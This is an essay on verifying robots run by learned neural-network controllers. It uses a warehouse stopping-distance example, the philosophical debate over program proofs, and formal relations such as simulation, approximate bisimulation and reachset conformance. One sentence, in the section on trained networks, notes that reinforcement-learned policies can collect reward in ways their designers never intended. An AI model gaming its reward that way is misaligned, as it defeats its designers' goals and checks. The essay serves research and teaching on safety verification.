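# Verifying learned robots through models that people can understand

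## How robots are verified with models, and what a learned controller changes

Verification means determining whether a system meets its requirements. For a robot, most safety requirements concern movement. An arm must stay out of the space where a person is standing, for example, and a vehicle must stop before it reaches an obstacle. Engineers can run the robot and watch what it does, or they can describe it mathematically and prove properties of the description. They have long relied on descriptions simple enough for a person to read and use to predict what the robot will do.

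In control engineering, the plant is the physical part of the system, which here means the robot's body and its surroundings. The controller is the program that reads the sensors and commands the motors. Together they form a closed loop, because each command changes the plant and the controller responds to that change in the next sensor readings. Safety is a property of the whole loop, so the same braking program can work on dry concrete and fail on a wet floor.

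A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must or must not do. For example, "the distance to the nearest obstacle always stays above zero" can be checked, while "drive carefully" is too vague. Temporal logic expresses such statements as formulas, using operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" along with the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous measurements, adds time limits and a score for how much a run kept or broke the rule by.

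### A robot driving at a wall

A warehouse robot is heading straight for a wall at 2 m/s. Its controller makes a decision every 0.1 s. The motors can accelerate it at no more than 1 m/s², and its engineers assume that the brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s². How far away must the wall be for the robot to be allowed to speed up?

In the worst case, the controller chooses full acceleration now and cannot change that choice until its next decision, 0.1 s later. In that time the robot travels 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m, and its speed rises from 2 to 2.1 m/s. Its braking distance is then the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 2.1² / (2 × 2) = 1.1025 m. The total is about 1.31 m, so the controller must brake now if the wall is closer than that.

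Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, give the general rule. Write *v* for the speed, *b* for the braking rate, *A* for the greatest acceleration and *ε* for the longest time between decisions. The robot may accelerate only if its distance to the obstacle exceeds

$$v\varepsilon+\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}.$$

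The first two terms add up to the 0.205 m that the robot covers before its next decision, and the last is the 1.1025 m it needs to brake. A robot that braked at once would need only *v*²/2*b*, which is 1 m in the example. The other 0.31 m is the distance covered while accelerating for a tenth of a second, plus the extra braking distance due to the added speed.

Their model repeats a cycle in which the controller chooses an action and the robot then moves according to the equations of motion for at most *ε* seconds. Using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix digital decisions with continuous motion, they proved that a robot following the rule never hits a stationary obstacle, on straight or curved paths. The proof shows that every cycle preserves one condition. If the robot is further from the obstacle than its braking distance *v*²/2*b* before a decision, it still is at the next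 decision, whether it brakes or takes a permitted acceleration. The proof uses symbols rather than specific numbers, so the result covers any speeds and braking power, provided the real robot keeps to the values its engineers put in.

This model deliberately treats the robot as a point, with the obstacles enlarged to compensate, and leaves out the battery, tyres and floor. Choosing what to leave out takes judgement. The dynamic window algorithm, the obstacle-avoidance method that Mitsch and colleagues analyse, assumes a controller can set speed instantly. They add acceleration to their model because a real robot takes time to change speed. A model like theirs is an engineering abstraction, meaning that it comes from physical knowledge and a person can work through it by hand.

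### Why verifiers work on a model

The alternative is to drive the robot at the wall many times and see whether it stops. Engineers do this, and they should, because a test on the real machine includes the effects of the tyres and the floor. However, each run covers only one combination of speed, load and starting distance, so testing can find faults but can't show that none are left.

Numerical requirements make verification harder. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) discusses a requirement of the form "fewer than one accident per million hours". To check it directly, a company would have to put the unverified system into service to accumulate those hours. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would need almost 14 months to reach a million hours, and at the maximum permitted rate, the company would expect a single accident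 in that time.

So verifiers work with a more convenient substitute for the robot. Leahy and colleagues describe a process in which verifiers start from requirements, then choose a model and a tool. If a system is too complex to verify by direct proof, they build an abstraction that keeps the characteristics relevant to the requirement, and prove the requirement for that abstraction. Or they run many synthetic tests in a simulator, which is especially useful when a failed test on the real robot could hurt somebody. A simulator is also a model, usually a far more detailed one, but a simulated test shows only what happened in that test.

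Model checking is the classical way to check more than single runs. The verifier describes the system as a finite set of states and lists which states can follow each state under each action. A program then explores every possible sequence and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample, such as a sequence in which the robot hits the wall. The difficulty is that the number of states multiplies with each added variable. If the warehouse robot's distance takes 500 values and its speed 200, there are 100,000 combinations to explore. Adding its sideways position and heading, at 100 values each, raises the total to a billion.

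For continuous motion, verifiers more often compute a reachable set, which contains all the states the system can reach from given starting states within a given time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between computing this set forward and backward. The set computed forward from the robot's present state shows whether the robot can hit the wall. If the robot accelerates for one interval and then brakes, the far edge of the set is 1.3075 m ahead, so the robot cannot reach a wall at 1.4 m. The set computed backward from the wall contains every combination of distance and speed from which a collision is possible. If the brakes deliver exactly 2 m/s², a robot that is less than a metre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s will hit it whatever its controller does.

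### Replacing the written rule with a trained network

The controller in the example of the robot and the wall could instead be a neural network, which is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, come from training. The network takes in sensor readings and outputs actions. Roboticists call such a controller a learned policy.

Most learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a robot, usually a simulated one, through a huge number of attempts. A reward function scores the results, and training adjusts the network's parameters to favour actions that score well. In imitation learning, people perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training fits the network to their recorded actions. Neither method requires anyone to write explicit rules, such as when to brake. Manganaris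 and colleagues point out that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can collect reward in ways its designers never wanted, and that one trained by imitation can fit its demonstrations too closely and do badly in other situations.

The 1.31 m limit still applies when a trained network replaces the written program, because it follows from the brakes, the motors and the decision interval, which are unchanged. But the engineers can no longer check that the controller respects the limit by reading it. The written program contains an inequality that determines when the robot brakes, and anyone can look it up. The trained network may brake at 1.5 m in every trial, but that distance results from all its parameters together, and nobody chose it. If the network works from camera images, it may contain no quantity that corresponds to distance.

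The engineers also cannot easily tell what else the braking depends on. In People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi*, Lu Baichun, who instructs humanoid robots at a car factory in Liuzhou, says that changes in lighting, humidity or the surrounding setup can affect how the robots perform. The stopping formula includes none of these. An engineer who knew that lighting mattered could add it to the model, but there is no obvious limit to what else might affect a network's behavior.

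The robot maker Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that a single network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++ in its humanoid. No one could keep a program that long in their head, but people wrote each part for a purpose, and an engineer could take one part out and study it. The network has 10 million parameters, and studying one of them on its own would tell an engineer almost nothing. It commands the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, using reinforcement learning in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel.

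Researchers have methods for proofs that include the network, but so far they have used them mostly on small simulated systems. Leahy and colleagues called it an unsolved problem to verify the behaviour and decisions of the large, opaque components now going into robots.

### Learned robots at work in 2026

The most ambitious learned policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. Developers start with a model already trained to connect pictures and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) report that most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Many also take in the robot's joint positions, and they usually produce a "chunk" of several future actions at a time. Some designs pass a readable intermediate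 result, such as a subtask in words or a path across the image, to a second network that controls the robot's movement. An engineer can inspect this result, but the final step from it to motor commands is still learned.

Large models of this type compute only a few times a second. The old formula still gives the stopping distance, and using it doesn't require understanding the network. If the warehouse robot got a new decision three times a second instead of ten, with no faster layer underneath that could brake in the meantime, its stopping distance would grow from 1.31 m to about 2.08 m.

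High scores on standard tests are weak evidence of how a model will behave outside them. One model in Kadam and Parsa's survey averages 97.1% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. But they also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

Companies are deploying learned policies anyway. At Xiaomi's electric-car plant, a humanoid controlled by a vision-language-action model of about 4.7 billion parameters fits self-tapping screws. InfoCity's *Xiaomi elektromobil zavodunda humanoid robotları işə saldı* (2026) reports a 90.2% success rate over three hours of continuous work. At a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, a wheeled humanoid whose makers used reinforcement learning moved 60 containers an hour in a trial lasting more than eight hours. It succeeded in over 90% of its pick-and-place attempts, according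 to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. Telexistence's convenience-store robots also use vision-language-action models, which AWS describes as mapping observations directly to motor commands.

In warehouses, the German company Sereact has begun using its model Cortex to handle goods that customers return to the fashion retailer Zalando. Nobody can write out all the rules for handling items like crumpled clothes in torn bags. Amazon's case is less clear. It has put a 62-billion-parameter model called FAR-1 into about 500 robots and plans ten times as many in 2027. But Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots* (2026) describes a system mainly for interpreting scenes and reasoning about them, and Amazon has not disclosed which tasks the robots do.

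Homes are harder for these robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids, running a later model called Helix 2.5, completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. A version without pretraining on human behaviour completed 9%. The number of robots involved is still small compared with the five million industrial robots operating worldwide in 2025, a total that covers every kind of controller.

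Almost all the published figures are task success rates from testing, and they don't show what the robot did in the runs that failed. Dropping a screw and hitting a colleague would both count as failures. Where the risk to people is plain, companies can fall back on the older remedy of physical barriers. BMW reports using additional safety barriers and partitions for a ten-month pilot with one of Figure's earlier humanoids. A fence can protect people whatever controller the robot uses, but it is little help in a bedroom or a warehouse aisle that people share with robots.

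The controllers also change quickly. Sereact (2026) says it can now turn a robot's mistakes into a retrained and tested policy in days rather than weeks. Each new version has to pass a threshold on simulated cases held back from training, and then a test at a real station. A proof about the exact parameters of one version would not necessarily hold for the next. Results that depend only on the robot's body and its surroundings, such as the stopping distance, would still apply to both. But on its own, such a result only specifies what the controller must do, and the network may not do it. Can a model that a person understands still support a claim about a robot like this?

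## The argument from a model to a robot

When engineers prove something about a model and then trust the robot, they rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Every behaviour that the model allows meets the specification.
2. Every behaviour that the robot can show is one that the model allows.
3. Every behaviour that meets the specification is one that people want.
4. A competent person can check the model and the specification.

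Therefore the robot will behave as people want.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 to 3 alone. Premise 4 concerns how anyone could know that the others are true. If a team had a flawless model that none of its members understood, their robot would be safe, but they would be taking premises 2 and 3 on trust.

### What each premise needs

A mathematical proof is enough to establish premise 1. For the robot driving toward a wall, Mitsch and colleagues proved that every run their model allows ends without a collision.

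Premise 2 is a claim about brakes, floors and sensors, so it has to be checked by measurement. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet, and the brakes slow the robot at only 1 m/s² instead of the assumed 2. At 2 m/s, the rule still permits the robot to accelerate when the wall is just over 1.31 m away. If it does, it needs 2.41 m to stop, and it hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a robot on that floor.

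Engineers can make premise 2 more likely to hold by choosing a model that allows more behavior. If they assume only 1 m/s² of braking, the model covers the wet floor too, but the robot has to start braking 2.41 m from the wall. A model can also allow too much for premise 1 to hold. If the brakes in the model might not work at all, it would cover almost any real robot, but no distance would be safe. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes this problem for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. A model loose enough to cover everything the surrounding traffic might do will probably produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

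No proof can establish premise 3, because it compares a formula with what people have in mind. In an example from *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a programmer wants a program that factors numbers, and specifies that for any number C it must return two numbers whose product is C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, tries it on 14, and gets 1 and 14. Ruling out 1 as an answer is not enough, because −1 and −14 would still pass. *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which the specification is a statement that is always true, so a one-step proof verifies any program. Similarly, a robot can satisfy a requirement to keep its distance from the wall above zero by never leaving its charging station.

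Mistakes of this kind matter in practice. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. For learned systems, Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the whole machine rather than the network. Nobody knows how to write a precise specification for recognising a pedestrian in an image, but it is much easier to specify that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object.

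Premise 4 is a claim about people, and only experiments with people can test it. The premise doesn't require anyone to read the proof. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that proofs about programs would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. As the logician Jon Barwise summarised their reasoning ten years later, mathematicians read each other's proofs and find the mistakes, but proofs about programs are so long and dull that hardly anybody wants to read them. Barwise's reply, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, suggested that computers could help to weed out the faulty ones. A computer can check every step from a model to a theorem, but it can't check that the warehouse has no wet patches, or that "never touches an obstacle" is what the customer meant.

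### Smith, Fetzer and the limits of proof

Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, and it opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The radar was actually picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The people assessing the threat didn't believe the warning, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

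Smith argued that the program worked correctly in terms of its model, but that the model was too simple. A proof would probably not have helped, because the designers would have based both the program and the specification on the same model, which left out the moon. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" and call what they prove "relative consistency", meaning that two formal descriptions agree. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but Smith wrote in 1985 that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. Researchers have since devised formal tests of whether a model matches a machine, but a proof about the model still can't establish that match.

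Smith makes the same point about simulation, which is another way of working inside a model. This matters more for learned robots than for the programs of 1985, because developers train many policies in simulation. If the simulated floor differs from the real one, a policy can do well in every simulated run and still slip on the real floor. Smith thought that nobody would accept a program without a trial in its real setting, and that a proof was at best extra insurance.

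The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it by deduction. But a program running on a computer causes physical events, and Fetzer held that deduction alone can't establish what a physical thing will do. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

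The article caused an uproar. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists (1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that Fetzer had attacked a goal nobody in the field held. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, did hold it. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. A reader later pointed out that Barwise's version of the quotation lacked the words "in any given environment". Those words make some difference, because deducing what a program will do in a stated environment is a much more modest goal than deducing what it will do in the world.

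W. R. Bevier and two co-authors also replied that an electronic gate on a chip matches its logical description so closely that the difference hardly matters. They regarded verification as a physical science that makes very accurate predictions about running programs. Barwise agreed with Fetzer that a proof concerns a mathematical model, and he called confusing a model with the thing it describes the "Fallacy of Identification". But all applied mathematics concerns models, and people have good reason to rely on it wherever they have good evidence for the model.

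In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a February 1990 post to an online discussion group, Fetzer defended the claim that proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence about how a program will perform, and said that they should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with Fetzer, found almost nothing in the summary to disagree with.

Verification in practice fits this modest position. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein what was left to test in seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions are all formally verified. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, timing properties, and whether the kernel's interface is what its designers intended. The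 last item is premise 3, which is tested by trying out the kernel.

For a robot, the reply about electronic gates deals with only the easy part of the problem. Chips match their logical descriptions extremely well, but tyres match equations of motion much less closely, and Barwise thought a computer's surroundings and users were far harder to model than the computer. Fetzer was right about the kind of support premise 2 needs, but engineers can get much more of it for some parts of the machine than for others.

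### The Kopetz principle

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the distinction between models and machines central to the study of systems that combine computers with physical processes. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), he notes that engineers who have analysed an equation often say "the system is stable", when strictly they have shown that the equation is stable. He suggests that any definitive statement about a system, including that it is safe or reliable, is really about a model of it. He calls this the Kopetz principle, after Hermann Kopetz of the Vienna University of Technology, from whom he learned it.

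The principle is too broad as stated, because "The robot hit the wall on Tuesday" is a definite statement about a robot. A version from a 2012 talk by Lee, which egdaylight reproduces, covers only "many (predictive) properties". This version is hard to dispute, because people need some idea of what a robot is like to predict what it will do in untried conditions, and the prediction can only be as good as that idea.

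Lee uses "fidelity" to mean how well a model matches its object. A conclusion about the model also holds for the machine if the fidelity is good enough, but fidelity is always approximate. Engineers allow for this with safety margins, proving that a controller works for a range of parameter values, not just their best estimate of each one.

A more detailed model does not always have higher fidelity. Lee's example is a collision between two rigid objects. A physicist can model how the surfaces deform and how sound waves travel through the material, but the numbers this requires are so uncertain that a much simpler model may predict the outcome as well or better. Making a model simple enough for people to read therefore does not necessarily make it less accurate.

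### Scientific and engineering models

Lee also distinguishes how scientists and engineers use models. A scientist looks for a model that matches an existing thing, while an engineer often starts with a model, as a design, and tries to build a thing that matches it. Lee (2016) writes in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* that when the model and the thing disagree, a scientist concludes that "the model is flawed", whereas an engineer concludes that the physical realization is. For example, Boyle's law needs correcting if a gas doesn't behave as it predicts, but a manufacturer throws away a chip that doesn't carry out the logic in its design. Manufacturers have become so good at making chips match their designs that a chip can perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years without an error.

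A conventional robot involves both uses of models. The braking rule for the warehouse robot is an engineering model, and if the program doesn't follow it, somebody fixes the program. Likewise, a buyer can send back brakes that deliver only 1.8 m/s². Engineers can keep the floor dry and swept, but mostly they have to find out what it is like and describe it, as a scientist would.

There is a good case that learning moves the controller from the engineering side to the scientific side. Seshia and colleagues observe that in most traditional verification the system is "precisely known", because it is a C program or a circuit description, and the main task is to simplify it. A trained network has no such design behind its behaviour. If engineers watch a robot brake 1.5 m from the wall in 200 trials, they may write "brakes at 1.5 m" into their model. If it then brakes at 1.2 m in trial 201, they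 learn that their model was wrong, having treated the statement as a hypothesis about a robot they made themselves.

This kind of hypothesis is also risky. Paulson says that an experienced motorist can drive a car briefly and judge how it would handle on a steep hill or a dirt road. Software doesn't permit this kind of judgement. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. He was writing about ordinary programs, but the worry surely applies to networks that fail after small changes to a scene. Unlike a physicist's hypothesis about friction, a hypothesis about a policy may also be out of date within days, if the developers retrain the policy as quickly as Sereact does.

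Learning turns the description of how the controller behaves into a scientific model, but the robot still has to meet its specification. Developers set requirements and reject networks that miss them. When a new version falls short of Sereact's threshold on simulated cases, for example, the company has reason to change the network and not the threshold.

### Is a trained network really unknown?

A strong objection to the idea that a trained robot needs a scientific model is that a network is a formula, and its developers already have all of it. They have every parameter and can compute the output for any input, so they don't have to guess at its workings from outside, as physicists do with an electron. On this view, the uncertainty about a learned robot remains in the plant and the sensors. Barwise came close to this position on ordinary programs, describing models of programs and computers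 as in "above average shape" and adding that even the solar system is easy to model compared with a computer's users and surroundings.

The reply is correct about premise 2, as far as the network is concerned. If the model contains the network's own formula, it matches the network as well as any model matches a program. But a person can't use it. Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, notes that an explanation of billions of arithmetic operations is not useful to humans, who can follow only a few steps of reasoning. So premise 4 fails, and premise 1 becomes much harder to prove. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues thought that a network was difficult to model even after its training had stopped, and they had in mind networks with thousands of parameters. The networks that control robots today are far larger.

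Engineers could replace the formula with a readable rule, such as "brakes at 1.5 m". A person can check that rule, but premise 2 is then in doubt again. Unlike a physicist, engineers could in principle settle the doubt by calculating whether the network ever departs from the rule over a stated range of inputs. That calculation is usually infeasible for large networks, so engineers run trials and generalise from them, as a scientist would.

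The plant and the sensors also cause more uncertainty when a network replaces a written rule. The written braking rule needs a single distance from its sensor. If that reading can be up to 5 cm too long, the engineers add 5 cm to the limit. A network that works from camera images uses thousands of pixels, so premise 2 depends on which images the warehouse can produce, including those with reflections, shadows or the new poster by the loading bay. For a car in city traffic, Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a model would need. The reply is right that the uncertainty is still in the surroundings, but a written rule limits which of their features can affect the robot, and training a network on images removes most of that limit.

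### Restricting what nobody can describe

In *A fundamental look at models and intelligence* (2019), a keynote abstract, Lee accepts that predictability seems to disappear as AI spreads, but argues that analysable engineering models can still be used to "circumscribe the behaviors of learning-based systems".

One way to do this is to restrict the network without trying to describe it. In the warehouse, a short program could brake the robot whenever its measured distance to the wall fell below the 1.31 m limit, whatever the network commanded. Otherwise, the network's commands would go through unchanged. If the robot failed to brake at the limit, the engineers would repair the robot and keep the rule, so the model would be an engineering model again. Premise 2 would then depend on the short program, the distance reading and the brakes, and not on anything inside the network. Lee's 2024 talk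 compares such limits to flight-envelope protection, which restricts what a human pilot can make an aircraft do and likewise needs no readable model of the pilot's brain.

Verifying a robot through a model protects people only from dangers that somebody has put in the model. For example, a rule about walls does not stop a robot from dropping a box on someone's foot.

Lee had also become gloomier by 2024, and argued that certainty and intelligence are conflicting goals. Part of the argument uses Bayes' law, the formula for updating the probability of a statement *S* after an observation *O*:

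$$p(S\mid O)=\frac{p(O\mid S)\,p(S)}{p(O)}.$$

If someone is already certain of *S*, then *p*(*S*) is 1 and *p*(*O* | *S*) equals *p*(*O*), so *p*(*S* | *O*) is 1 whatever they observe. Certainty therefore rules out learning, which Lee considers necessary for intelligence.

The mathematics is right, but it applies to one statement at a time. A robot can have a fixed rule for stopping and still learn to fold shirts. The argument is more troubling when the fixed statement is false. If the designers permanently set the assumed braking deceleration to 2 m/s², the robot will keep using that figure on a wet floor, even if it takes longer to stop. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers identify the assumptions a proof depends on and choose ones the system can check as it runs. The warehouse robot could measure its deceleration each time it brakes, and drive more slowly when the figure falls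 below 2 m/s².

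## What it means for a model to be faithful

Liu and Althoff (2018) observe in *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots* that no model reproduces a real robot exactly. Engineers therefore use weaker relations that still let some conclusions about the model apply to the robot. A sound abstraction includes everything the robot can do, and usually more. An approximate abstraction differs from the robot by at most a stated distance. Statistical conformance uses samples of behaviour to bound the model's error with a stated confidence.

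### Sound abstraction

Computer scientists describe both the robot and its model as transition systems. A transition system has a set of states, some of them starting states, and a rule that determines which states can follow each state. Each state has an output, the part that an observer can see. A full state of the warehouse robot would include its position, its speed, the temperature of its tyres and the water on the floor. The model's state has only the speed and the distance to the wall. The output of both is the distance to the wall.

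A simulation relation pairs states of the robot with states of the model so that three conditions hold:

1. Every starting state of the robot has a partner among the model's starting states.
2. Partners have the same output.
3. Whenever the robot can move from one state to another, the model can move from any partner of the first state to some partner of the second.

Despite the name, this has nothing to do with running a simulator. It means that the model can match the robot move for move.

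Because of this matching, the robot is safe if the model is safe. The robot starts in a state that has a partner in the model, and each time the robot moves, the third condition guarantees a matching move for the model. So for every run of the robot, the model has a run with the same outputs throughout. A proof that no run of the model hits the wall therefore also proves that the robot cannot hit it.

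A faithful model can do everything the robot can, but it may also do things that the robot can't. A proof that every run of the model stays clear of the wall therefore also holds for the robot. But if some run of the model reaches the charging station, the robot may still be unable to get there.

Suppose someone has mopped the warehouse floor, so the brakes slow the robot at 1.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 2. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and accelerates with the wall just over 1.31 m away, as the rule permits, it covers 0.205 m before braking and then needs 2.1² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.47 m to stop. The total is about 1.68 m, so it hits the wall at roughly 1 m/s. As in the earlier example of a wet floor, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply. The third condition fails because, after a tenth of a second of braking, the model's speed has dropped from 2.1 to 1.9 m/s in every run, while the robot's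 has dropped only to 1.95 m/s, so the model has no state to pair with the robot's.

Engineers can repair the model by letting the deceleration take any value from 1.5 to 2 m/s². The model then allows moves to 1.95 m/s, 1.9 m/s and every speed in between. Such a model is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several next states without assigning them probabilities. Lee, in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguishes nondeterminism, which concerns what can happen, from probability, which concerns how likely it is. The robot now has to be safe under the weakest braking in the range, so the minimum distance at which it may accelerate rises by 28%, from 1.31 m to 1.68 m. The proof needs almost no new work because it treats the braking rate as a symbol.

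A simulation relation carries over a wide class of requirements, including temporal-logic formulas about what happens in every run, but it requires knowing the states of both systems. Althoff (2023) points out in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* that a real machine provides only measurements, so simulation relations are useful for comparing two models whose equations are known, but not a model with a robot.

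### Why sound models turn cautious

A sound model has to cover the worst case of everything it leaves out, so the robot must act as if that worst case holds even when it doesn't. On a dry floor, for example, the robot could safely accelerate with the wall 1.5 m away, but the repaired rule forbids it.

These losses add up. Suppose that a wet floor reduces the deceleration by 0.5 m/s², a full load by 0.3 and worn tyres by 0.2. A model that includes none of these variables has to allow for all three losses at once. That leaves a deceleration of 1 m/s² and a distance of 2.41 m, even if the warehouse never runs a fully loaded robot with worn tyres on a wet floor.

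If a verifier asks whether the robot may accelerate 1.5 m from the wall, the tool will return a counterexample in which the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² and crashes. If the floor is always dry, no real run matches this counterexample. Verifiers call it spurious, because it results from detail missing from the model and not from a fault in the controller. Seshia and colleagues feared false alarms of this kind from a very loose model of traffic.

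In 2000, Edmund Clarke and four colleagues published an automatic method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A program starts by checking a coarse, sound model. If it finds no violation, the system is safe. If it finds one, it tries to replay the violation on the detailed system. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real. If the replay gets stuck at some step, the coarse model has grouped together states that behave differently, so the program splits them and checks again.

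In the warehouse, the first split would separate dry floor from wet. The rule then has two lines, 1.31 m on dry floor and 1.68 m on wet, and anyone can still read it. Splitting by load and tyre wear as well gives eight cases, and ten such splits give 1,024. The robot can also use the shorter distances only if it can tell which case it is in. A robot that can't detect water has to keep to 1.68 m everywhere.

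*Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis* (Edwards, 2024) describes a common way to handle continuous quantities, which is to divide the state space into regions and use a simpler model in each. The number of regions multiplies with each added variable, just as the number of states does in model checking. Edwards adds that it is easy to add regions but much less clear how to remove them. Refinement therefore tends to make the model harder for a person to read. Since each split is made to remove one false alarm, it need not match any distinction an engineer would draw.

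Refinement is also harder for robots than for software because of the replay step. Engineers can replay a program's counterexample on its code, which a computer can analyse, but they have to replay a robot's on either another model or the machine itself. If they set up the crash on the real floor ten times and the robot stops every time, the counterexample may be spurious, or the floor may have been too dry during those trials for the crash to happen.

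### Approximate abstraction

Requiring partners to have the same output is very strict for continuous quantities such as distance. In 2007 Antoine Girard and George Pappas introduced approximate bisimulation, the starting point for *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022). *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) defines it in the same form as the exact relation, except that the outputs of partners may differ by up to ε. (Here ε is a distance, not the time between decisions as in the stopping formula.) The "bi" means that the pairing works in both directions, so each system can match the other's moves to within ε.

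*Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) states what follows for safety. If the robot *S* and the model *M* are related in this way, then

$$\mathrm{Reach}(S)\subseteq N(\mathrm{Reach}(M),\varepsilon),$$

where Reach is the reachable set and *N* adds every point closer than ε to it. If the model always stays more than ε from anything unsafe, the robot is safe too. The engineers therefore have to prove a tighter specification. Instead of "the distance to the wall stays above zero", they prove that it stays above ε.

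Matching in both directions limits how far the model can overestimate what the robot might do. A sound abstraction may include crashes that the robot could never come near, but with an approximate bisimulation, any crash in the model lies within ε of something the robot can do.

A single ε is a crude measure, though. If the robot starts at 2 m/s, accelerates for a tenth of a second and then brakes, its stopping point on the mopped floor differs from the old dry-floor model's by 0.37 m. The difference is 0.10 m from 1 m/s and 0.80 m from 3 m/s, so an ε large enough to cover 3 m/s is 0.70 m larger than needed at 1 m/s. Errors can also accumulate. If the wheels slip by 1%, the robot is half a metre off after 50 m, so a small ε holds only if something keeps correcting the robot's position or the claim covers a short run.

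Approximate relations still pair up states, so engineers prove them between two sets of equations. For a physical robot, engineers need a relation they can test with measurements.

### Reachset conformance

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, proposed a relation that uses only outputs. A robot *S* is reachset conformant to a model *M* if, for every sequence of commands *u* and every time *t*,

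$$\mathrm{Reach}_t(S,u)\subseteq\mathrm{Reach}_t(M,u).$$

At each moment, every position the robot could be in must be one the model could be in, but whole runs don't have to match. In the paper's example, the system swings back and forth between −0.5 and 0.5, while the model is an object that sits still somewhere between −1 and 1. The two have no run in common, but the system never leaves the model's range. "It never goes past 1" therefore carries over from the model to the system, but "it never moves", which is true only of the model, does not.

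Roehm and colleagues chose the weaker relation partly for practical reasons. The usual alternative requires every run of the system to also be a run of the model, which they say leads to "very bloated and incomprehensible abstract models". It is also stricter than safety requires. Althoff reports a proof that safety properties carry over from the model to the system exactly when reachset conformance holds. Nothing weaker would be enough, because if everything outside the model's reachable set is unsafe, the model is safe by definition, but the robot is safe only if it also stays inside that set.

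To run the test, engineers record the robot's outputs for a sequence of commands, compute a set that contains every output the model could produce under the same commands, and look for a measurement outside that set. Because measurements contain errors, a measurement is evidence against the model only if the whole ball of possible true values around it lies outside the set.

Roehm and colleagues tried this on an autonomous car, using a model with 28 variables in place of the real car. Their simple model had six variables and treated the car as a bicycle. They generated 5,000 two-second manoeuvres at 15 m/s, and used an algorithm to pick four that together covered nearly as much as the full set. They then varied how much unexplained error the simple model allowed in the car's speed and sideways slip. For many of these settings the test found a counterexample, which proved that the bicycle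 model was too narrow.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Engineers can prove that one model conforms to another, but Althoff stresses that with a real machine they can only check the samples they have. They can always make a model pass by adding enough nondeterminism, but this leads to more caution, so current methods look for the smallest additions that work. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2025) calculate these additions for nonlinear models, and can even build a conformant model from data alone, without knowing the equations beforehand. This saves engineering work, but a reader is less likely to understand an equation that a program finds this way than a braking rate.

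### Statistical conformance and simulation-gap functions

With some assumptions about how engineers chose the tests, a series of results that all match the model puts an upper bound on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 300 test stops, in conditions picked at random from those it will work in, and its deceleration is between 1.5 and 2 m/s² every time. If 1% of all stops fell outside that range, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops fall outside the range.

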